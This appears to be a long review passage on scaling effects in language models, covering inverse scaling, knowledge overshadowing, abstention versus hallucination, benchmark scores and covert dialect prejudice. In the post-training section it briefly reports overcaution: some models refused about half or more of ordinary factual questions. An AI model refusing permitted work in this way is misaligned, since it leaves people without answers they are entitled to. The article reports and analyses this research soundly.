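The rule "a bet was right if it won" fits every example in the prompt but gives the wrong answer to the final question. A small model learns neither this rule nor the intended one, so it scores about 50%. A larger model can learn the simpler rule from the examples and then get nearly every final question wrong. The examples are all labelled correctly, but they don't show which of the two rules the user intends.

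### Imitated falsehoods

Language models also learn the misconceptions that people write down. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. McKenzie and colleagues report that larger models were less likely than smaller ones to answer correctly in the original TruthfulQA experiments.

*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) gives an example from the multiple-choice version. When the question is what to take for a viral infection, the model should assign a higher probability to rest and fluids than to a full course of antibiotics, which do not work against viruses. In the first form of the test, the one true option must have the highest probability. The second form often has several true options, and their combined probability must exceed that of the false ones. Both forms measure the probability the model assigns to each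 statement in context, so a model may do badly even if it could explain the misconception when asked directly.

The effect is milder in code generation. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, larger versions of OpenAI's Codex still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but the gap between a model's results on clean and buggy prompts grew with model size. Buggy code in the training text probably tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that predicts this text well would tend to add bugs after a buggy prompt, even when the user wants correct code.

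Post-training can change this. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which human feedback reversed the decline on questions about common misconceptions. Results for base models on TruthfulQA are therefore weak evidence of how truthfully chatbots built from those models will answer.

### Reversals in still larger models

In the main reply to the contest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the same prompts on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest had nearly twice as many parameters as any model in the contest and about 4.5 times the training compute. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. The other four tasks, Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown and Prompt Injection, still showed inverse scaling.

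Scores on the six U-shaped tasks fell and then rose as model size increased, but on four of them (Memo Trap, NeQA, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction), the 540-billion-parameter model still scored below the smallest model. The other two, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, showed strong U-shaped trends.

Wei and colleagues then added one solved example to each prompt. Of the four tasks on which accuracy had still declined with model size, three now showed a U-shaped trend and Redefine showed a flat one. But on six of the ten tasks that were now U-shaped or flat, the largest model did little or no better than the smallest. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose with size on four tasks, including NeQA, and was near 100% at every size on Modus Tollens. On Memo Trap, accuracy still dipped slightly in the largest model. Solved examples did not always help other model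 families. McKenzie and colleagues found that such examples made all the models they tested worse on Sig Figs.

The models in the PaLM comparison also differ in how much data they were trained on. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens, whereas the published compute figure for the 540-billion-parameter model implies about 780 billion. The smallest model's results on each curve therefore reflect both its size and its limited training data. With only four sizes, it is hard to say where a trend changes direction.

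### The distractor-task account

Wei and colleagues suggest that each contest task contains both a true task and an easier distractor task. On NeQA, the distractor is to answer the question without the "not". Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, which leads them to the wrong answer. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the true task.

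With two answer options, a simple formula expresses the idea. Let t be the share of items on which a model performs the true task and d the share on which it performs the distractor. If it guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = 50% + (t − d)/2

Suppose a model does the task in the prompt on some questions, follows a learned pattern to the wrong answer on others, and guesses between two options on the rest. A small model that only guesses scores 50%. A medium model that does the task on 10% of questions and follows the pattern on 70% scores 20%, and a large model that does the task on 85% and follows the pattern on 5% scores 90%. Accuracy falls when the share of questions on which the model follows the pattern grows faster than the share on which it does the task, even if the model is getting better at the task.

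The account explains why a score can fall below chance, which a lack of ability alone would not explain. But it is hard to test, because suitable values of t and d can produce almost any curve, and the account does not predict the model size at which t overtakes d. Wei and colleagues call it speculative. They did not measure performance on the distractors separately, and note that this would be an imperfect test because the two tasks can interact. A U-shaped average can also arise in other ways, for example if easy and hard questions have opposite trends.

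The account is most plausible for NeQA, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, where the intended task is harder than the distractor and a more capable model might eventually learn it. It is less clear that size alone would solve Memo Trap, because a model that predicts text better also memorizes the usual ending of a phrase more strongly, and it must still learn when to ignore that ending.

### What GPT-4's score shows

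The best-known reversal was on Hindsight Neglect, where OpenAI reported that accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4. On a graph, the jump looks like the right-hand side of a U.

However, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's parameter count or how it was trained. Parameters, data, design and post-training may all have changed, and McKenzie and colleagues could not determine whether the version OpenAI tested had gone through RLHF. They also doubted whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors. The result shows that a language model can do the task, but not that added parameters caused the improvement.

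On the other tasks, GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. It did badly on Memo Trap, so the changes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not eliminate the tendency to repeat familiar phrases.

### Declines during training

The best-controlled evidence on parameter count comes from Michaelov and Bergen, who used the Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested all eight sizes on the contest's ten multiple-choice datasets and both forms of TruthfulQA, at eight points in training from 4 billion tokens to the end.

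Researchers picked all 12 tests because of earlier reports of inverse scaling, but accuracy fell significantly with parameter count on only five: Memo Trap, Hindsight Neglect, Pattern Match Suppression and both forms of TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose with size on Resisting Correction and showed no significant trend on the other six.

On the same five tests, accuracy also fell as training continued, and it fell faster in the larger models. The 12-billion-parameter model also declined on Redefine, Repetitive Algebra and Resisting Correction, though it had been among the best models on Resisting Correction until late in its training. Its parameter count did not change during training, so more text alone can produce a decline. This fits the idea that models decline because they get better at predicting the training text, which can result from either more parameters or more data.

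The six flat results are weaker evidence than they look. Training the 12-billion-parameter model took about 2.2 × 10²² operations, just past the point at which accuracy on NeQA dropped in other model families. Anthropic's models went further, up to 52 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, and Michaelov and Bergen note that the two largest of these started to decline on NeQA, Sig Figs and Into the Unknown. The statistical tests also somewhat overstate certainty, because they treat 64 measurements from eight training runs as independent.

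Michaelov and Bergen also found that the four proposed causes do not neatly separate the tasks that declined from those that did not. One cannot reliably predict a new task's trend from its category alone.

### Common knowledge displacing rarer knowledge

In the contest tasks, a learned pattern usually conflicts with an instruction. A common fact can also displace a rarer one when the training data contain both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In one of their examples, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

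To measure the effect, they trained models on artificial statements made of random tokens. Most statements in a group shared one answer, while a few differed by a short sequence of tokens and had another answer. The error rate R is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is right. They report that R follows

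R = γ log(S/S₀)

Here S is the parameter count, and γ and S₀ are constants estimated from the results. If the law holds, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the error rate. They report laws of the same form for how much more often the common statements appear and for the length of the shared wording relative to the part that differs. None of these laws can hold indefinitely, because the error rate cannot exceed 100%.

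The evidence on size is much weaker than the formula suggests. The models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters include five Pythia sizes, but all the larger models come from other families (GPT-J, Mistral and Llama). Training settings also differed in the fine-tuning experiments, which trained existing models further on artificial facts. The batch size was 16 for Pythia and Phi-2 but 1 for GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Mistral. All were trained for 40 passes over the data, so the larger models received about 16 times as many parameter updates for the same data.

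An earlier paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reports each model's error rates on artificial statements of the same kind. These rates make it possible to separate the effect of model size from that of model family. The ratios below are common to rare statements, and the average also includes error rates at 25:1 and 50:1.

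| Model | Parameters | Error at 10:1 | Error at 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
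| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3% | 100.0% | 90.6% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

Within Pythia, the average rises by only 4.8 percentage points over a 17.5-fold increase in size, and most of that rise occurs between the two largest models. Phi-2 scores 6.6 points higher than the Pythia model of the same size. At a ratio of 100:1, the largest Pythia model makes slightly fewer errors than the smallest. Frequency has a clear effect in every model, but much of the apparent effect of size could come from differences between model families.

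The 2025 law predicted error rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8.0%. This result is limited as a test of size because the fine-tuning experiments used the same mixture of model families.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model often still has the information it seems to ignore. Their correction compares next-token probabilities with and without one word of the prompt hidden, and favours tokens that depend on that word. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on Memo Trap proverbs from 28.8% to 41.9% without further training.

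### Repeated tool calls in small models

Copying from the prompt is another learned habit that can override the task, and here one study found that larger models did better. AI agents act by writing tool calls, which are short commands that another program runs. If a call fails, the program usually adds the call and an error message to the transcript and lets the model try again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

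It had the opposite effect in all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The three sizes of the SmolLM2 family allow a comparison by size:

| SmolLM2 | Probability of the failed call after the error | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.875 | 43% |
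| 360 million | 0.753 | 41% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.476 | 27% |

An exact repeat means the model would reproduce the failed call token for token if it always chose the most probable next token. Every model received the same failed calls. If each had been tested on its own mistakes, the larger models would probably have had harder ones to fix, which would have made the models harder to compare.

Gumaan also separated the effect of the failed call's presence from the effect of the error message by replacing the error with a neutral acknowledgement. The call's presence accounted for 83% of the increase. This part was smaller in larger SmolLM2 models, while the effect of the error message hardly changed. The larger models therefore copied less but were no better at using the error message. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability. Replacing the call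 with a short description of the failure, however, nearly eliminated exact repeats.

The comparison is cleaner than the one behind the overshadowing law, but it includes only three released models, which may differ in how much text they trained on and are tiny by current standards. A line through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan rejects this as a forecast. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

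### Retests on recent models

The contest results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and leading models no longer show several of the failures. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a retest of nine contest tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can reason at length before they answer. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. More reasoning usually helped or made no difference, although the paper's main finding is that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some other tasks. Memo Trap was again an exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with extended reasoning than without. The retest did not compare sizes within a family, so it cannot show whether the improvement on the other tasks came from model size or training methods.

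The conflict between learned patterns and the prompt persisted in 2026. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that Sunday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. The models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly.

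The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is direct evidence that the same memory can help with one question and hurt with another. However, the models ran without extended reasoning, which users can often turn on. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost much less accuracy than the other models, so a model can recall a riddle well and still notice the change. The study did not isolate the effect of model size.

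Two other studies from 2026 did compare sizes, with mixed results. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gave models a written description of a place and then a misleading question about it. Within the Qwen3 family, resistance to the question rose loosely with size, from 10 points out of 30 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to as much as 20.5. Model family mattered far more than size. The smallest Qwen3 model beat both Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 2, and Gemma 3 12B, which scored 4. The newer Gemma 4 model of the same size scored about six times as much as Gemma 3 12B.

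*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined models that process images as well as text. The smaller model beat the larger one in a minority of comparisons, mostly in spatial reasoning across several images, visual perception and some science subjects. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more likely to choose plausible wrong options on tests that require a lot of knowledge. When they repeated 375 of the smaller model's wins with step-by-step reasoning, its median lead fell to zero. The larger model came out ahead in 101 cases, but the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96. The lead would probably have narrowed somewhat on any retest, because the researchers had selected cases in which the smaller model won. Many of the pairs included mixture-of-experts models, so differences in active parameters or training may explain some of the smaller models' wins.

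## Wrong answers, abstention and the detectability of errors

A model that knows more facts can still give more wrong answers, because it may also guess more often when it doesn't know. An accuracy score hides this, since it gives a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same zero. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 10 | 27 |
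| Abstains | 30 | 3 |
| Right share of the answers given | 86% | 72% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 25% | 90% |
| Right minus wrong | 50 | 43 |

Model B is more accurate, but A gave a wrong answer to only 10 of the 40 questions it did not get right, while B did so on 27 of 30. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, A scores 50 and B scores 43. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) divides this score by the number of questions and calls the result Effective Reliability.

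Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. If each error subtracts k points, A scores 60 − 10k and B scores 70 − 27k, so A leads when k exceeds 10/17, or about 0.59. Someone who wants ideas and will check them all may prefer B, while someone looking up drug doses should prefer A. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues on similar grounds that a benchmark score alone cannot establish reliability, which depends on the tasks a user brings and on what counts as a failure for that user.

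### Calibration and the decision to answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a model that answers few questions correctly can be well calibrated if its confidence is low. It also differs from abstention, because a model may have a good internal estimate of how likely it is to be right and still answer every question.

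The scoring rule determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs k and abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is positive only when

p > k/(1 + k)

If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90%. Most tests have no penalty. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence during post-training. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) took this argument as the starting point for a test that does penalise errors.

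Penalties create a different problem, because a model that refuses every question scores zero and can outrank models that try to answer. On Jackson and colleagues' test, which deducted one point for each wrong answer (k = 1), a score of zero would have ranked fourth among 36 models. They suggest that a half-point penalty might be fairer, since a model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 out of 100 instead of 0. The model that refused most often in their test still attempted 42% of the questions.

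### Larger and post-trained models in three families

The best-known evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge is a paper in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The models with known sizes ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. The questions came from five domains:

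| Domain | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Obscurity of the city |
| Science | Answer basic or graduate-level multiple-choice questions | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit a given text | Length of the texts and amount of change |

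The researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed and used the replies to convert every measure of difficulty to one scale, from 0 to 100. A question's difficulty is the percentage of average people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for example, has a difficulty of about 35. The researchers asked the models each question in 15 wordings and used a program to sort about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response could be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text that did not answer the question.

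Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because avoidant responses became rarer and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Avoidance rarely rose with difficulty, so the models did not reliably decline the questions they were most likely to get wrong. They also made errors on easy questions, with the one exception of GPT-4 in science, which was almost perfect on the easier ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, after adjusting for lucky guesses in science, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

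Nine pairs of models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA 2, help to separate the effect of size from that of post-training. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained version with the same parameter count and pre-training. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more incorrect answers, so post-training had a large effect at a fixed size.

Size had an effect too. Among base models, incorrect answers increased considerably with training compute, even though correct answers did too. The share of non-correct responses that were wrong, which was 25% for model A and 90% for model B, also rose. Zhou and colleagues plotted compute instead of parameter count, but all four GPT-3 base models were trained on 300 billion tokens and the BLOOM base models on 350 to 366 billion, so differences in compute within each family came almost entirely from differences in parameter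 count.

However, much of the avoidance in base models was irrelevant or garbled text. Such text from a small model isn't a sign of caution, and a recognisable but wrong answer from a larger model is in one sense an improvement. When post-trained models avoided a question, the response was more often a form of "I don't know", but this happened too inconsistently to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. The study is therefore good evidence that wrong answers replaced non-answers, but weaker evidence that size made models less cautious.

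### How well people spot the errors

An increase in wrong answers would matter less if users noticed the errors. Zhou and colleagues separately showed people the models' responses and asked them to label each one correct, incorrect, avoidant or unsure. They looked for a range of difficulty in which the models seldom erred and people seldom accepted an error as correct. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Elsewhere, people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. The models' own confidence may not help much, because RLHF damages calibration, according to findings the researchers cite.

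Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four outside experts. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper rigorous but noted that the human participants were not specialists. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, at the same university, objected that anagrams, additions and geographical puzzles are especially hard for language models and that few people use the models for them. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He expected the findings to hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, but saw a marked improvement when he tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid said the results confirmed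 an existing suspicion.

These objections make the study a poor guide to how often current models err. They weaken the comparison between base and post-trained versions less, because both answered the same questions.

### Hallucination in models trained on a knowledge graph

When a released model gives a wrong answer, researchers usually can't tell whether it forgot the fact or never saw it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by training models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. For example, an entry can link an album to one of its tracks. The models had 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, and the three training sets contained about 6.5 million, 65 million and 557 million facts.

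The researchers gave a model a subject and a relation and let it supply the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, if the training data did not list that object for them.

For a given training set, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. The largest model, trained longest on the smallest set, still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. No model's error rate fell below 50% on facts it had not seen. With model size and the number of passes over the data fixed, a bigger training set led to more hallucination, because each fact appeared only once per pass and the model could seldom infer it from the others. Reaching 5% took at least 20 passes and a model about ten times larger than the size implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' results for that amount of text.

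Hallucination fell further, to about 1.5%, when the model always chose its most probable next token. Many prompts had several right answers, such as the names of a paper's authors, and the model gave fewer of them under this setting. A model can therefore reduce its errors by making fewer claims, as it does when it abstains.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to detect

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag the hallucinations that remained. They generated five answers to each prompt, labelled them, and trained a separate detector for each language model. The best detectors were copies of the language model with all their parameters retrained to detect hallucinations, so a larger model had a larger detector.

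The detectors' accuracy tended to rise with model size, but accuracy means little when errors are rare. If a model is wrong only 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Hron and colleagues therefore relied on precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Setting a detector to flag fewer answers generally raises precision but lowers recall. The area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted across all such settings, summarises the detector's performance. This area was smallest for the largest, longest-trained models, and the researchers concluded that hallucinations become harder to detect as models grow.

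The conclusion is stronger than this measure can support, because precision depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whichever model produced them. For 1,000 answers from each model, the results would be:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 50 | 95 |
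| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| Wrong answers missed | 100 | 10 |

The detector distinguishes right from wrong equally well in both cases, yet its precision falls from 89% to 30%. The area under the curve also falls with the error rate. A detector that flags answers at random gets an area roughly equal to that rate, which is 0.5 for the small model here and 0.05 for the large one. One caption in the paper incorrectly states that the area does not depend on the share of hallucinations. In the limitations section, however, the researchers acknowledge that the imbalance strongly affected the detectors and that they did not adjust for it.

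The experiment shows that anyone who checks flagged answers from a larger model can expect more false alarms for each error found. It does not show that the errors are harder to detect, and in the example the large model's user is left with far fewer undetected errors. The models were also tiny by current standards and learned from bare facts instead of ordinary text.

If a model's confidence were well calibrated, it could be used to detect errors. Hron and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model predicted fairly well which multiple-choice questions it would get right, except on rare or unfamiliar material, where errors are most common.

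### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Asking the same question again is another way to catch an error. It works if the model gives a different answer each time, and fails if the model repeats the same wrong one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, separated the two kinds of error with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

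Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistakes, to 1, when its mistakes follow no pattern.

A simple version scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and measures error as the squared distance from 1. Two models could both be 80% accurate, with one always failing the same 20 questions out of 100 and the other having a 20% chance of failing each question. The first model's variance is zero, so its incoherence is too. The second model's error on each question is 0.20, made up of a squared bias of 0.20² = 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 80%. Asking each question many times and taking the most common answer would correct most of the second model's errors but none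 of the first's.

For multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues used a version that works with probabilities:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options on one attempt, and f̄ is a form of average of f over all attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Both were estimated from at least 30 attempts at each question.

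To study size, they tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Total error fell with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell more slowly on hard questions. For instance, if squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance only from 0.20 to 0.15, total error halves while incoherence rises from 40% to 60%. A larger model can therefore be better overall even if inconsistency accounts for a larger share of its error.

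The effect was clearer in an artificial task. The researchers trained small transformers of several sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but bias shrank much faster with size than variance did.

In language models, the inconsistency of errors depended more on the length of the reasoning than on model size. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, errors became more inconsistent as reasoning grew longer, and the relationship was nearly identical for every size of Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but their developers have not disclosed their sizes. Averaging E attempts by o4-mini on GPQA divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

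If the Qwen3 pattern is general, repeated questioning should still help detect a larger model's errors on hard questions but help less with its few errors on easy ones. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a noisy trend in one model family, and the effect of size varied between the paper's experiments.

### Accuracy and hallucination rates in current models

The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its AA-Omniscience test, which Jackson and colleagues introduced in November 2025, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, software, and science and mathematics. The models answer without search or other tools. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, whereas the models in Zhou and colleagues' study had no system prompt. Another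 model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

With c, p, i and a as the numbers of responses in those four categories, the main measures are:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong. Each of the three measures can be calculated from the other two, and an asterisk below marks a figure calculated this way from rounded values.

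| Model | Test date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | −10* |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 0* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 49%* | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | −6* |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | Early 2026 | 56% | 90%* | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Early 2026 | 55% | 50%* | 33 |
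| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59%* | 11% | 54 |

The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed questions most models had come to answer correctly, so these rows are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The results closely resemble the example of models A and B. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Fable has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, and Carbon has the highest net score.

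The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% and an accuracy of 54%, so about 42% of its answers were false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* pointed out that the rate does not mean 91% of them were. A model can also have a high rate but few errors overall. On the original questions, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, according to Artificial Analysis, so it was wrong on about 24% of the test and had a hallucination rate of about 73%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was wrong on nearly as much of the test, about 22%, but had a rate of only 26%. The rates differ because Fable answered four times as many questions correctly, which left far fewer for it to get wrong.

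How much a developer gains from reducing hallucination depends on how others weight it against accuracy. According to a breakdown by the AI writer Raschka, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. A one-point rise in accuracy therefore raises the index as much as a two-point fall in the hallucination rate.

### Size or post-training as the explanation

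Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with model size, as expected for a test of factual recall. In the Qwen3.5 family, it rises from 1% at 0.8 billion parameters to 31% at 397 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from early 2026. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's narrow lead in accuracy at the time might be due to its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion total parameters.

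Jackson and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and that parameter count poorly predicted the net score. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, outscored models of similar or larger size. Later in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can reach that rate only by declining or partially answering almost every question it does not get right.

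Several comparisons point to post-training instead. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. But Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma about 3%, so Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%. The models are almost the same size and got the same share right, so neither size nor knowledge can account for the gap.

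Google's Gemini models changed in a similar way. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy barely changed while the hallucination rate fell by about 40 percentage points, or 38 according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google has not disclosed the size of either model, but a change in parameter count would normally affect accuracy too, so the drop more plausibly comes from the newer model guessing less readily.

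Post-training can also make models answer more questions that they should decline, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' pairs of models, or make them decline too many. GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused about half or more of the questions in KGHaluBench.

Overall, model size better explains differences in accuracy, and post-training better explains differences in hallucination rate. The second claim is less certain, because models from different makers also differ in training data and design, and even the two Gemini versions may differ in more than post-training. A direct test would apply the same post-training to several sizes of one base model and compare how often each one guesses instead of abstaining. The nine pairs from BLOOM and LLaMA 2 come closest, but they date from 2022 and 2023, before developers had much reason to reward models for abstaining.

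## Prejudice, variety and likeness to human language

Training a model to predict text does not directly reward fairness, variety or likeness to human readers. It can even work against these qualities, because models learn stereotypes from their training text just as they learn misconceptions.

### Overt and covert prejudice

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found that larger language models generally showed less overt prejudice against African Americans but more covert prejudice. To measure overt prejudice, they had models describe a person whom the prompt called Black or white. To measure covert prejudice, they left race out of the prompt and quoted something the person had said in either African American English or Standardized American English.

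The covert test adapts the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues' version, matched guise probing, has four steps.

1. Take two texts with the same meaning. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in SAE.
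2. Put each text into the same prompt, such as "A person who says [text] tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each of 37 adjectives, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", as the next word.
4. For each adjective, divide the probability after the AAE text by the probability after the SAE text, take the logarithm, and average over all pairs.

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after the AAE text and 0.4% after the SAE text, the score for "lazy" is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective with AAE. The researchers used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. They got similar results when they repeated the test with 2,000 AAE and SAE tweets that were not translations of one another.

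To compare sizes, they calculated a stereotype strength. This is the average score of the adjectives that a 1933 study had recorded as stereotypes of African Americans, minus the average score of the other adjectives. A strength of 0.1 means that switching from SAE to AAE makes the stereotypical adjectives about 11% more likely relative to the others. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the figures for each model:

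| Model | Parameters | Covert strength | Overt strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 120 million | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 350 million | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| GPT-2 | 770 million | 0.105 | −0.006 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.089 | 0.041 |
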